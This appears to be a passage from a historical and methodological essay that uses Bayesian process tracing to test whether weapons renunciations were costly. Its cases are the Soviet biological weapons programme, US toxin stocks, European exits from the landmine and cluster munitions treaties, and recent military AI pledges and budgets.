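The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972. According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved a massive expansion of the country's offensive biological programme at the end of 1971. The programme violated the convention from its entry into force in March 1975. Soviet and American negotiators had removed provisions for on-site inspection and a ban on research from the British draft. These changes made cheating easier, but the Americans agreed to them too, so they are poor evidence that Moscow was planning to cheat.

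The expanded programme used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses deadlier, hardier or more resistant to treatment. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health carried out the work, along with a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Together they had 40 to 50 facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight factories were ready to start making agents if a major war seemed likely, and together they could produce thousands of tons within a year. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them, though its stockpile still consisted of older, unmodified strains.

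Most employees were not supposed to know what the work was for. Slides for a University of Maryland (2013) book presentation describe two cover stories. The first was that an institute did civilian research, and the second, which was itself secret, was that it worked on defence against germ weapons. At Vector, the main Biopreparat institute for viruses, only 30 of the 4,200 staff had clearance for offensive work.

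Someone who examined the Soviet programme in the late 1960s would probably have expected Moscow to lose little from a ban. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes a small programme that was making no significant advances. Igor Domaradskij, a Biopreparat scientist, claimed that the military command had considered closing it. Most senior officers thought that nuclear weapons had made germ weapons unnecessary, and American officials reached a similar conclusion in 1969. Judged by the earlier trend, then, neither country had to give up much under the convention, but the Soviet Union had to give up a great deal if judged by the plan its leaders had just approved.

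The people who pressed for that plan had mixed motives. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted Soviet biology to catch up with the West after the state had suppressed genetics for decades. He seems to have decided that the leadership would fund the new science if it promised weapons. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military's biological work, had to defend his programme against officers who thought it useless. The University of Maryland slides describe the defence ministry as "not enthused" with the new direction, and the ministry partly continued its old methods.

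The Soviet military had spray tanks for medium bombers and clusters of small bombs to deliver biological agents. Neither could reach the continental United States except Alaska, and Leitenberg found no evidence of a biological warhead for an intercontinental missile, so the likely targets were Europe and China. The cheating is strong evidence that people with influence over the Soviet leadership wanted the programme, but weaker evidence that the weapons would have been useful in a war, because institutes and directorates, like armed services, also value a programme for the money and jobs it brings.

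The American renunciation may have made a Soviet programme more attractive. If the United States had no biological weapons and did not expect to face any, a secret Soviet arsenal would have been a bigger surprise. The slides list this chance of a unilateral advantage among the possible Soviet motives. If that motive was important, the Soviet programme might have stayed smaller had the Americans kept theirs, and its size in the 1980s would be too high a baseline.

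Even so, complying with the same convention meant giving up almost nothing for one party and a great deal for the other. By April 1972 the United States had already closed its offensive programme and destroyed most of its stocks, so signing mainly made that decision harder to reverse. The Soviet Union would have had to abandon a large programme just as it was beginning. It cheated instead, which avoided most of that loss but meant paying for secrecy. A state can therefore give up much less than a treaty requires of it.

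### How the programme became known

In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, near a military biological plant. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The CIA suspected an accident at the plant and asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on biological weapons, to examine the evidence. He was sceptical, according to the National Security Archive, partly because the intelligence came mostly from second-hand reports by Soviet doctors. In the 1990s Meselson led a team that investigated in Sverdlovsk and concluded that the anthrax had come from the plant.

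Outsiders learned the scale of the programme only when insiders defected. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. In *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, Hoffman (2010) uses papers kept by a Central Committee official to recount how the American and British ambassadors delivered a protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990. Soviet leaders continued to deny everything. Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat, defected in 1992. The same year, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in violation of the convention.

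Pasechnik defected almost 18 years after the Central Committee's decision. A historian writing in 1985 would have had suspicions about Sverdlovsk but no reliable account of what the Soviet Union had built. For a weapon that is easy to hide, a clean record over ten or fifteen years is therefore only weak evidence that a state has complied.

The Soviet papers also show that officials are not always candid in secret documents. Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, described the programme to Gorbachev in a letter the day after the protest. Hoffman calls his account very selective and concludes that Soviet officials were lying to one another. Only four people reportedly knew everything about the biological programme, so Zaikov's letter, unlike the American policy review, had few rival readers to check it. When the Foreign Ministry proposed in January 1990 to exchange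 some information with the Americans, the defence minister objected, and the ministry backed down the next day.

Nobody outside Russia can be sure whether or when the programme ended. In September 1992 Russia agreed to open its military biological sites to the United States and Britain, but talks on how to do this had collapsed by 1996, and the three main military institutes stayed closed. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia again claimed that the Soviet work had been purely defensive. The State Department judged, in a report covered by The Washington Times (2025), that Russia still had an offensive programme, which had "continued and evolved" from the Soviet one.

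### Substitution and leftover stocks in the United States

The United States did not run a secret offensive programme on anything like this scale, but some of its scientists and officials tried to keep parts of what Nixon had renounced. His announcement in November 1969 left out toxins, and scientists at Fort Detrick began rewriting their research proposals around them. Nixon renounced toxins too less than twelve weeks after the announcement.

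Substitution of this kind shows that the scientists wanted to keep working, and perhaps that they thought toxins were worth studying. It is weak evidence of whether the army needed the weapons, because laboratory staff facing closure would probably have moved to whatever subject was still allowed. The government could have let the work continue under another name, but it closed the gap, which is better evidence of what the government wanted.

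The CIA kept toxins for five years after the president had ordered their destruction. William Colby, the agency's director, testified in 1975 to a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church that a search had found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom in a little-used storeroom (U.S. Senate, *Unauthorized Storage of Toxic Agents*, 1976). The CIA had worked with a special division at Fort Detrick since 1952 to develop poisons and ways of delivering them secretly, including a dart the victim would not notice.

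The stock seems to be weak evidence that the United States still valued toxins. By Colby's account, the project had dwindled in its last years to maintaining a stockpile, and the agency knew of only one occasion when anyone had carried the shellfish toxin on an operation. That was in 1960, when the pilot Gary Powers took some inside a silver dollar on his flight over the Soviet Union, to kill himself if captured, but didn't use it. Only two or three CIA officers at a time had access to the work at Fort Detrick. Church described the case as employees evidently disobeying a presidential order, which is different from a government deciding to cheat.

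Wampler describes a much larger illegal stock, including 100 grams of anthrax as well as smallpox, which does not match what Colby said the search had found. The longer list may describe agents that Fort Detrick held for the CIA before the programme closed, since the hearings also reproduce a draft plan for such a stockpile, dated 16 February 1970, two days after the toxin announcement. Wampler also suggests that such revelations helped motivate the Soviet programme, but they can't have caused its expansion, which Soviet leaders approved about four years before the hearings.

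From about 1965 the FBI and the US Army used double agents to mislead the Soviet Union about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969 they also claimed, falsely, that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The White House staff and the CIA learned of the deception in 1971, and it stopped by the middle of that year. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials that it had not influenced the Soviet decision to violate the convention. But a Soviet analyst who believed the messages would have had what looked like good evidence that the American renunciation was false.

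### Why Washington did not rebuild its arsenal

In 1969 Admiral Vannoy had warned of a strong Soviet biological capability that the United States could not match, and by the 1980s American officials thought they were facing one. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested to Moscow several times about Sverdlovsk. In an assessment since declassified, the CIA judged that the Soviet Union was using genetic engineering to look for new agents and could produce enough for weapons within months of starting.

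The United States spent more on biological defence but did not reopen its offensive programme. When Pasechnik confirmed suspicions about the Soviet programme, American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow to shut it down, raising the matter as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. The American response fits the 1969 judgement that a country with a large nuclear arsenal did not need germ weapons to deter an enemy who had them. It is useful evidence because the United States was in a situation where it might have missed the weapons, and it still did not try to get them back.

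The United States also stopped producing chemical weapons in 1969, but in December 1987, citing the Soviet chemical threat, it began making a new kind of nerve gas shell. American officials could therefore reverse a halt when they wanted a weapon enough. The comparison with biological weapons is imperfect because no treaty in force in 1987 banned the possession of chemical weapons. To rebuild a biological arsenal, the United States would have had to break or leave the convention and replace the plant it had given away. Those obstacles, which did not exist when Nixon made his decision, may explain some of its restraint in the 1980s.

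### Leaving the landmine and cluster munitions treaties

Between December 2025 and February 2026, five European states left the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. All five border Russia, although Lithuania and Poland do so only at the exclave of Kaliningrad.

| State | Joined | Mines destroyed under the treaty | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | About 4,100 | 27 December 2025 |
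| Estonia | 2004 | None reported | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | About 2,400 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | About 1 million | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | About 1 million | 20 February 2026 |

The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended withdrawing from the Ottawa Convention on anti-personnel mines on 18 March 2025. They argued that the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown sharply since their countries joined, and that their forces needed freedom to choose their weapons. Finland announced its own plan to withdraw two weeks later. All five parliaments approved withdrawal by large majorities.

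Lithuania had already left the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many small bombs over an area. Its parliament voted in July 2024 to withdraw, and on 6 March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the treaty. The government argued that Russia was using these weapons in Ukraine and that a country preparing to defend itself should not rule out effective weapons in advance.

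The governments' next steps differed. Officials in Lithuania and Finland said in July 2025 they expected their countries to start producing anti-personnel mines in 2026. In December 2025 Poland announced it would make them too, for its eastern border and possibly for Ukraine. But when Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, joined the recommendation to withdraw, he said his country had no plans to develop, stockpile or use the mines. Estonia was recovering an option it might want later and showing solidarity with its neighbours.

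Even in Lithuania, anti-personnel mines were a small part of the preparations. In May 2025 the government planned to spend about €1.1 billion on border defences, including about €800 million on anti-tank mines, which the 1997 treaty had never banned. Counting the whole sum as the cost of having joined the treaty would greatly overstate that cost.

### Cost at signing and cost later

These withdrawals don't prove that joining the landmine ban was a sacrifice. It probably wasn't one for the Baltic states, which destroyed very few mines and joined when they were entering NATO and Russia seemed much less threatening. Lithuania had reported no cluster munitions of its own, so it ended no programme and destroyed no weapons when it joined the convention banning them. It did give up the option of having them, which became much more valuable after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

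Finland gave up more at the beginning. It promised a reluctant army money for replacements and destroyed about a million mines. Its later withdrawal fits the earlier evidence that the army was giving up something it wanted. Poland also destroyed about a million mines, but the number alone isn't evidence that its army still had a use for them.

A strong objection to using any of this later conduct as evidence is that a government may regret a decision that was sensible when it was made. Suppose that officials joining a ban see a 10 percent chance of needing the weapon later and expect that going without it would then cost €500 million. The expected cost at signing is €50 million. If the threat appears, the loss rises to €500 million, but historians should not treat that as the price the officials had agreed to pay.

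The war in Ukraine also gave planners fresh evidence that mines could stop a modern army, as dense Russian minefields slowed Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023. Some of the later regret may therefore come from learning that mines were more useful than officials had believed, and some from the greater threat. Neither kind of regret shows what officials believed when their states joined the treaty.

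The objection holds for regret that follows a change in the threat, but later conduct can still be useful evidence. Historians can check whether anyone predicted the regret and how soon the behaviour began. Finland's army had warned about losing its mines before the country joined the Mine Ban Treaty, so the withdrawal makes that warning more credible. Soviet leaders expanded their biological weapons programme before they signed the Biological Weapons Convention, so no later threat can explain the decision to cheat.

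The terms of withdrawal affect how much a state later gives up by renouncing a weapon. A state can leave the landmine treaty with six months' notice, which limits how long it has to go without the weapon. But if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. Ukraine, which had joined before the invasion, was bound by this rule, and in July 2025 it declared that it was suspending its obligations, a step the treaty does not provide for. (The United States, which had refused to join, had been sending Ukraine anti-personnel mines since late 2024.) Ukraine's neighbours had a good reason to leave while they were still at peace, even if they had no immediate plans to lay mines.

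Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed in the treaty. Its government argued that withdrawals would weaken the stigma against a weapon that mostly harms civilians. Norway had campaigned for the ban in the 1990s, so leaving would have been more embarrassing for it than for Estonia. Its decision to stay doesn't show whether its army needed mines less than Finland's or its government was willing to accept a greater military disadvantage to protect the ban.

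## How much each kind of evidence should count

The evidence about a renunciation is usually mixed. By 1969 the United States was spending little on biological weapons, and less than it had a few years earlier, but the Joint Chiefs still wanted to keep them. One way to weigh each finding is to estimate how probable it would be if the renunciation cost the state nothing, and how probable it would be if the state gave up something it would otherwise have kept. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second.

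Suppose officials in a secret review would call a weapon useless in 90 percent of costless renunciations and 30 percent of sacrifices. A review that calls the weapon useless then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of a costless renunciation. A president giving a speech would probably call the weapon useless either way, perhaps in 90 percent of costless cases and 80 percent of sacrifices, so the same claim in a speech has a ratio of only about 1.1.

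Bayes' rule turns these ratios into a verdict. If *C* stands for costless, *S* for sacrifice and *E* for the evidence, then

*P*(*C* | *E*) / *P*(*S* | *E*) = *P*(*C*) / *P*(*S*) × *P*(*E* | *C*) / *P*(*E* | *S*).

The odds that the renunciation was costless, given the evidence, equal the odds before seeing the evidence multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, explain how to use this rule in process tracing, the practice of working out the causes of a single event from detailed evidence about it.

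How much a piece of evidence counts depends on which rival explanations are being compared. Suppose the police find a suspect's glove at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence against the suspect if the only other plausible killer is a stranger, but much weaker if the other is the suspect's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it. Likewise, the small American budget is good evidence against the idea that the government wanted a large biological arsenal, but it hardly counts against the idea that it wanted a cheap hedge.

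The starting odds also depend on how a historian divides the possibilities. Fairfield and Charman suggest giving each explanation the same probability when nothing favours one of them. If the only explanations are "costless" and "sacrifice", the odds for "costless" start at 1 to 1. If the historian splits "sacrifice" into a lost arsenal and a lost hedge, the odds for "costless" start at 1 to 2. Historians can avoid arguing about this by reporting only the likelihood ratios and letting readers choose their own starting odds.

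### Three findings or one?

Suppose a historian starts with even odds that a renunciation was costless and has three pieces of evidence that it was: a Pentagon study's conclusion that the weapon is useless, a reduced budget request, and testimony that the forces can do without it. Each has a likelihood ratio of 3. If they are independent, the odds become 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1, a probability of about 96 percent.

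But perhaps the defence secretary had already decided to drop the weapon, and his staff wrote the study, cut the request and prepared the testimony to suit him. In that case, once the historian has counted the study, the cut request and the testimony would be expected whether or not the weapon was useful. Their likelihood ratios are therefore 1, and the odds are only 3 to 1, a probability of 75 percent.

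Most real cases fall in between. If the budget request and the testimony each have a ratio of 1.5 once the historian knows about the study, the odds come to almost 7 to 1. Fairfield and Charman therefore require researchers to take account of the evidence already counted when they judge the probability of each new finding. This is easy to forget when an archive contains a dozen memoranda that all make the same argument.

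Fairfield and Charman concede that assigning numbers to qualitative evidence is quite arbitrary. They think it still helps locate disagreements, since two historians may agree about everything except how a service would have behaved if it had wanted the weapon. In *A Seminal Achievement*, his review of their later book, Bennett (2022) thinks the logic also helps researchers who prefer not to use explicit numbers.

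### The biological and toxin decisions

Some of the evidence about American biological weapons comes from a common source. Laird closely supervised the Pentagon's part in the 1969 review, so his office's recommendation adds little to what historians know about his own opinion. The White House judgements were not fully independent of one another either. According to Wampler, Matthew Meselson, a former Harvard colleague of Kissinger's, gave him studies arguing that the weapons were risky and of limited use. The National Security Council staff, who worked for Kissinger, reached much the same conclusion.

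Other findings are harder to trace to Laird or Kissinger. Research funding had been falling since fiscal 1964, long before either took office. General Wheeler was arguing against Laird when he admitted that the chiefs cared less about biological weapons than about chemical ones. In the 1980s, different officials did not rebuild the arsenal, even though they believed the Soviet programme was large. Each finding has another possible explanation (the cost of Vietnam, Wheeler's tactics, the legal obstacles to rebuilding), but none of these explains all three. Historians can therefore be fairly confident that the United States lost little by giving up its biological arsenal.

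The evidence that renunciation cost nothing is weaker for the research and the production plant, because the same findings also fit a government that wanted a cheap hedge. The United States probably did give something up by renouncing those.

The toxin decision is even more uncertain. Nixon's choice of the strictest option is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because he had his November announcement to protect whether or not toxins were useful. DuBridge and Laird's office wanted to leave room for synthetic toxins, and Packard attached the Joint Chiefs' military case for a wider programme to his own memorandum. Both suggest that toxins had some military value, though the stocks were tiny, which suggests the United States gave up little.

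The most useful missing evidence would show whether the army had money for its plan to mass-produce a toxin. Without it, the odds that the state gave up anything of value by renouncing the weapons should stay fairly close to where they started.

### Evidence that rules out and evidence that proves

Some evidence can eliminate an explanation but does little to confirm it. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) sorts evidence into four tests, using Stephen Van Evera's categories. An explanation must pass a "hoop test" to survive, but passing does not confirm it. For example, a murder suspect must have been in town that night to be guilty, but thousands of other people were there too. A "smoking gun" nearly proves an explanation, while its absence weakens the explanation only modestly. A "straw in the wind" shifts the odds slightly, and a "doubly decisive" test confirms one explanation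 and eliminates the rest.

Suppose that 95 percent of costless renunciations, but only 50 percent of sacrifices, involve no funded plan to continue the programme. A state with no such plan can still sacrifice an option or a hedge. Finding no plan then multiplies the odds that the renunciation was costless by 1.9, while finding one divides them by 10. The absence of a plan is therefore a hoop test, meaning that passing it supports the claim of costlessness only weakly, while failing it counts strongly against the claim.

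Suppose that for 20 percent of costless renunciations and 1 percent of sacrifices, a file shows that the government cancelled the weapon for technical failure before anyone proposed a ban. Finding such a file multiplies the odds that the renunciation was costless by 20. Searching complete records without finding one lowers those odds only slightly, to about 0.8 times what they were.

The five kinds of evidence about renunciations fit these tests roughly as follows:

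| Evidence | Usual strength | When it counts for more |
|---|---|---|
| Policy review | Straw in the wind, since officials may be defending a decision | Close to a smoking gun for "costless" if opponents of the renunciation admit in secret that the weapon is nearly useless |
| Budget | Hoop test: "costless" requires that no funded plan was lost | Nearly rules out "costless" if the renunciation stopped work the government would have kept funding |
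| Lobbying | Straw in the wind, since services defend most programmes | Stronger evidence for "costless" if a service that could block the ban accepts it without payment |
| Timing | Hoop test: "costless" requires that the ban did not cause the cancellation | Smoking gun for "costless" if the programme failed before anyone expected a ban |
| Later conduct | Weak hoop test, since most states comply either way | Nearly rules out "costless" if cheating was under way when the state signed |

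The battleship *Washington* fails the timing test because work on it stopped two days after the signing. The American laser programme Cameo Bluejay ended six years before the ban, after technical problems, which is close to conclusive evidence that the renunciation was costless. The Soviet Union decided to expand its biological programme just before signing the convention, and this nearly rules out the idea that the treaty required it to give up nothing.

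Collier warns against taking his categories of tests rigidly, because the same finding can belong to different categories depending on what the researcher already knows. Fairfield and Charman would drop the categories altogether, since evidence differs in degree and the likelihood ratio already measures that. They are right in principle, but the categories are a useful reminder that a finding can be strong evidence in one direction while its absence is only weak evidence in the other. Historians who have looked only for funded plans often forget this when they find none.

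### What the archives leave out

More documents do not help if they all mislead in the same direction. Officials write partly for the record, and once a president has decided to give something up, they have good reason to describe it as worthless. If they would do this in 60 percent of the cases where the state gave up something valuable, rather than 30 percent, the likelihood ratio of a dismissive secret review falls from 3 to 1.5. Papers written before the decision, or by people who lost the argument, are less likely to have this bias.

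Memoirs are weak evidence. Wampler notes that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the biological weapons decision in his memoirs. Yet Nixon was eager for credit at the time. According to the diary of H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, he had Kissinger brief the White House staff to stress that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved it. The omission is therefore surprising whether or not the decision was costless, and historians can learn very little from it about the cost.

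The delay is also long, more than 26 years for the main report of November 1969. Someone judging the decision in 1975 would have had Nixon's speech, some congressional hearings and the newspapers, but not the secret arguments for keeping the weapons. Governments probably release papers about abandoned weapons sooner than papers about weapons they still value. If so, the first cases historians can study will include too many renunciations that cost nothing.

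Open archives belong mostly to democracies, which creates another bias. A hostile legislature may force a democratic government to give up a weapon even without a ban, while a closed government can keep funding it. A historian who had only the American files on the Biological Weapons Convention would badly underestimate how much it required the Soviet Union to give up.

Failure to find evidence should count for less when archives are closed. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, a guide for people who evaluate education programmes, borrows the example of feeling for change in a pocket. If your hand finds nothing, the pocket is almost certainly empty, because you would have felt a coin. A historian who has read only a tenth of a ministry's files can't be as confident that a document doesn't exist, because it could be in the files they haven't read.

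Suppose an army would object in writing 80 percent of the time if it valued a weapon, and never if it did not. If all the files are open, finding no objection has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of the army not valuing the weapon. If only a tenth of the files are open, and an objection is equally likely to be in any file, a historian would find nothing 92 percent of the time even if the army valued the weapon, so the ratio falls to about 1.1.

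### Statistical studies of treaty membership

Researchers can compare many states that joined a treaty with many that did not, instead of reading one state's files. But the states that join may already be the most willing to do what the treaty requires, which is the selection problem that Downs and colleagues described.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, examined Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty. States that accept it agree not to restrict payments for trade and other current international transactions. Using data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, Beth Simmons had found that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. But the IMF usually encouraged countries to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions. Von Stein found that, beginning about four years before signing, the share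 of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent.

She used one equation to predict whether a state would sign, and separate equations to predict whether signatories and non-signatories would impose restrictions. The model allowed unmeasured influences, such as a government's commitment to open markets, to affect both signing and later behaviour. She concluded that selection accounted for between 31 and 95 percent of the apparent effect of signing. Signing itself made states 13 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions in their first year without them, and had almost no effect after that.

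Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract willing states and still restrain them when circumstances change. The treaty might also have caused some of the improvement before signing, if governments were preparing to keep their promise. Historians face the same difficulty when a weapons programme ends shortly before a ban.

They also found a technical fault in von Stein's model. It included a marker for the years after signing, which perfectly identifies states that have signed, and a model of this kind cannot produce correct estimates with such a marker. When they removed her correction for selection but kept the rest of her model, the estimated effect one year after a state's last restriction rose only from about 13 to 16 points. Most of the gap between her result and Simmons's therefore came from other choices, such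 as how to account for the passage of time.

Simmons and Hopkins then matched signatories with non-signatories that had similar economies and the same recent record of restrictions. They found suitable matches for 42 to 47 of 66 signatories, depending on how they filled gaps in the data. Signing reduced the chance of restrictions in the following year by 24 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4 to 43, which includes both a trivial effect and a very large one. Their criticism seriously weakens von Stein's figures, but matching cannot remove unmeasured differences, as they acknowledge.

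In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu applied a similar method to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, then compared similar countries inside and outside it. The estimated probability that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members.

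*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls Fuhrmann and Lupu's study the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that it settles the question. Governments that want nuclear weapons try to hide it, so researchers may be unable to measure the preference they need to control for. Nuclear programmes are secret, so their start and end dates are uncertain, and there are so few that recoding a handful could change the result. Fuhrmann and Lupu's own checks suggest that an unmeasured influence would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. Even so, CSIS suspects that no statistical method can isolate the treaty's effect.

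A historian studying one renunciation can use such averages mainly to set the starting odds. Von Stein's results would push them towards "costless", but the IMF was looking for countries ready to sign, and outsiders could see whether those countries kept their promise. Fuhrmann and Lupu's results push the other way because they suggest the NPT restrained some members that would otherwise have sought the bomb. Neither study covers a unilateral decision like Nixon's, so even odds are a reasonable place to start.

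## Testing pledges on military AI

When a government gives up an AI weapon, its own departments hold most of the evidence of what it had planned. The reviews behind today's pledges will probably stay secret for decades, but parts of the budgets, rules and contracts are already public.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary echoed the point. China had never said this before, according to Connecticut Public's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). The two leaders also spoke of developing military AI in a prudent and responsible manner, which is too vague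 to test.

The Lima statement committed the United States to nothing new. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise was broader than the statement, which covers the decision but not the information behind it.

AI is more likely to enter nuclear command through the information commanders receive than through the launch decision itself. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a Pentagon strategy called Joint All-Domain Command and Control, under which AI would help sort incoming data and speed up commanders' decisions. One of the strategy's five priorities is to bring in nuclear command and communications. A president could order a launch because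 of a machine's analysis, and a human would still have made the decision. The Lima wording did not restrict this work.

China publishes much less about its nuclear forces, so its baseline is mostly guesswork. The Communist Party guards its authority over the army closely and seems unlikely to have planned to let software make launch decisions. But the Pentagon has reported that China is working towards being able to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, which would leave only minutes to decide and make automation more tempting. Two months before Lima, China also declined to endorse a summit document in Seoul that called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. That document covered many other military AI issues, so the refusal is weak evidence that China planned to automate launch decisions.

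A state could want to automate part of its nuclear launch process. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which could pass launch authority to a small crew in a bunker if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. Soviet planners considered removing the crew but decided to keep it.

Neither the United States nor China is publicly known to have had a programme, budget line or doctrine for letting a machine decide on a launch, so the statement stopped no known plan. This is weak evidence by itself, because outsiders would probably not have heard of a secret programme.

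The 2022 promise is much better evidence, and it makes the statement look like restraint that required no sacrifice from the United States. The historian's initial judgment about China should change little. At most, both governments gave up an option, and not very firmly. The statement is a sentence in a meeting summary, with no inspections or legal force, so either government could change its mind without withdrawing from anything.

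### The 2023 declaration and the UN talks

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. More than 50 states endorsed it over the next two years, but China and Russia did not. Under the declaration, which is not binding, states should review the legality of military AI, test it, put senior officials in charge of the riskiest uses and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways.

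The Pentagon already had rules on most of these subjects and had updated its directive on autonomous weapons a month earlier. With the declaration, the United States was therefore asking other states to adopt something close to its existing practice. Some of them may have had to write new rules, but the declaration did not require any state to cancel a weapon.

UN talks on autonomous weapons provide better evidence because some states have refused limits there. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which also produced the ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026, their review conference in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Instead, a group of experts will work on an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference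 falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them.

The drafts from the last night show what the opponents would not accept. Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a plan to negotiate a binding protocol had majority support early in the week. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, its supporters had weakened the text to leave the legal status open, but it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3.30 neither was in the text.

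Russia argued that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. In *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, Mills (2026) lists Israel as a third opponent of a binding treaty.

These refusals suggest that the three governments thought a treaty might require them to give something up, but they don't show that any of them had a particular weapon in mind. Refusing took little effort, since a single objection was enough, and a state with no plans at all might object to keep its freedom. Løvold reports corridor talk that the head of the Russian delegation said he had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. If so, Russia may have been objecting to the whole process as much as to limits on its weapons.

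In working papers of 2018 and 2022, China very narrowly defined the weapons that states should prohibit. A weapon would have to be lethal and indiscriminate, impossible to stop once it had started, and able to learn to do things that humans did not expect. Few generals would want such a weapon, so a ban on those terms would require China to give up almost nothing. It could go on developing any autonomous weapon that people can switch off.

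In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Scharre and Lamberth reviewed past attempts at arms control and found that most successful bans covered weapons that were not particularly effective. If that pattern holds, a treaty that all the major military powers accept will probably require them to give up little. The 98 states could write a stricter treaty without those powers, but, as with landmines, it would not bind the states with the most to give up.

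### The American budget for autonomous weapons

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office that develops and tests drones. DAWG had received $225.9 million the year before. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported that this appeared to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

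If the United States had renounced autonomous weapons that spring, opponents would have greatly exaggerated by saying that the decision cost $54.6 billion of planned weapons. Only $1 billion of the request was in the regular budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The other $53.6 billion depended on a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. On 23 November, Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons* that Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, thought Congress was out of time to pass one.

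About 98 percent of the money had only been requested, and Congress may never provide it. If it doesn't, a pledge signed this winter would coincide with the shortfall, and someone reading the figures later might easily think the pledge caused it.

The money could also return under another budget heading. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises the administration for moving important programmes into one-time funding. It recommends about $92 billion more than the administration's regular request for a list of priorities that includes drones and defences against them. DAWG's budget could be far below the request while total spending on drones rises.

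The size of the increase is uncertain for a similar reason. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates and expands" oversight of unmanned systems and covers procurement, operations and training. Some of the $54.6 billion may therefore be older work under a new name. The Pentagon classed the request as research and development, but that category can also fund purchases. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney told reporters, "You can buy items with research and development".

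An even bigger problem is that these figures count unmanned systems, many of which are not autonomous weapons. A soldier may steer a drone by remote control, or choose the target and let software fly the drone there. A ban on weapons that select their own targets would affect only some of these drones, and the headline figures do not show how many.

Project names are also a poor guide. The Pentagon announced the Replicator initiative in 2023 to field large numbers of cheap drones. According to Defense One (2026), it dissolved Replicator in late 2025 and absorbed it into DAWG. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's drone efforts. Anyone who followed only the name Replicator would conclude that the United States had dropped the project in 2025, just before it asked for far more money for the same kind of work.

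The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is probably the most useful public baseline at the moment because it has a schedule. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a 30 November memorandum calls for the Pentagon to propose a commander by 7 January 2027 and for the command to begin operating by 1 October. If the Pentagon abandoned these dates after making a pledge, the timing would suggest a real cost. But the command needs legislation, so Congress could also delay it. According to the memorandum, the secretary could delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act, so much of the work could go ahead anyway.

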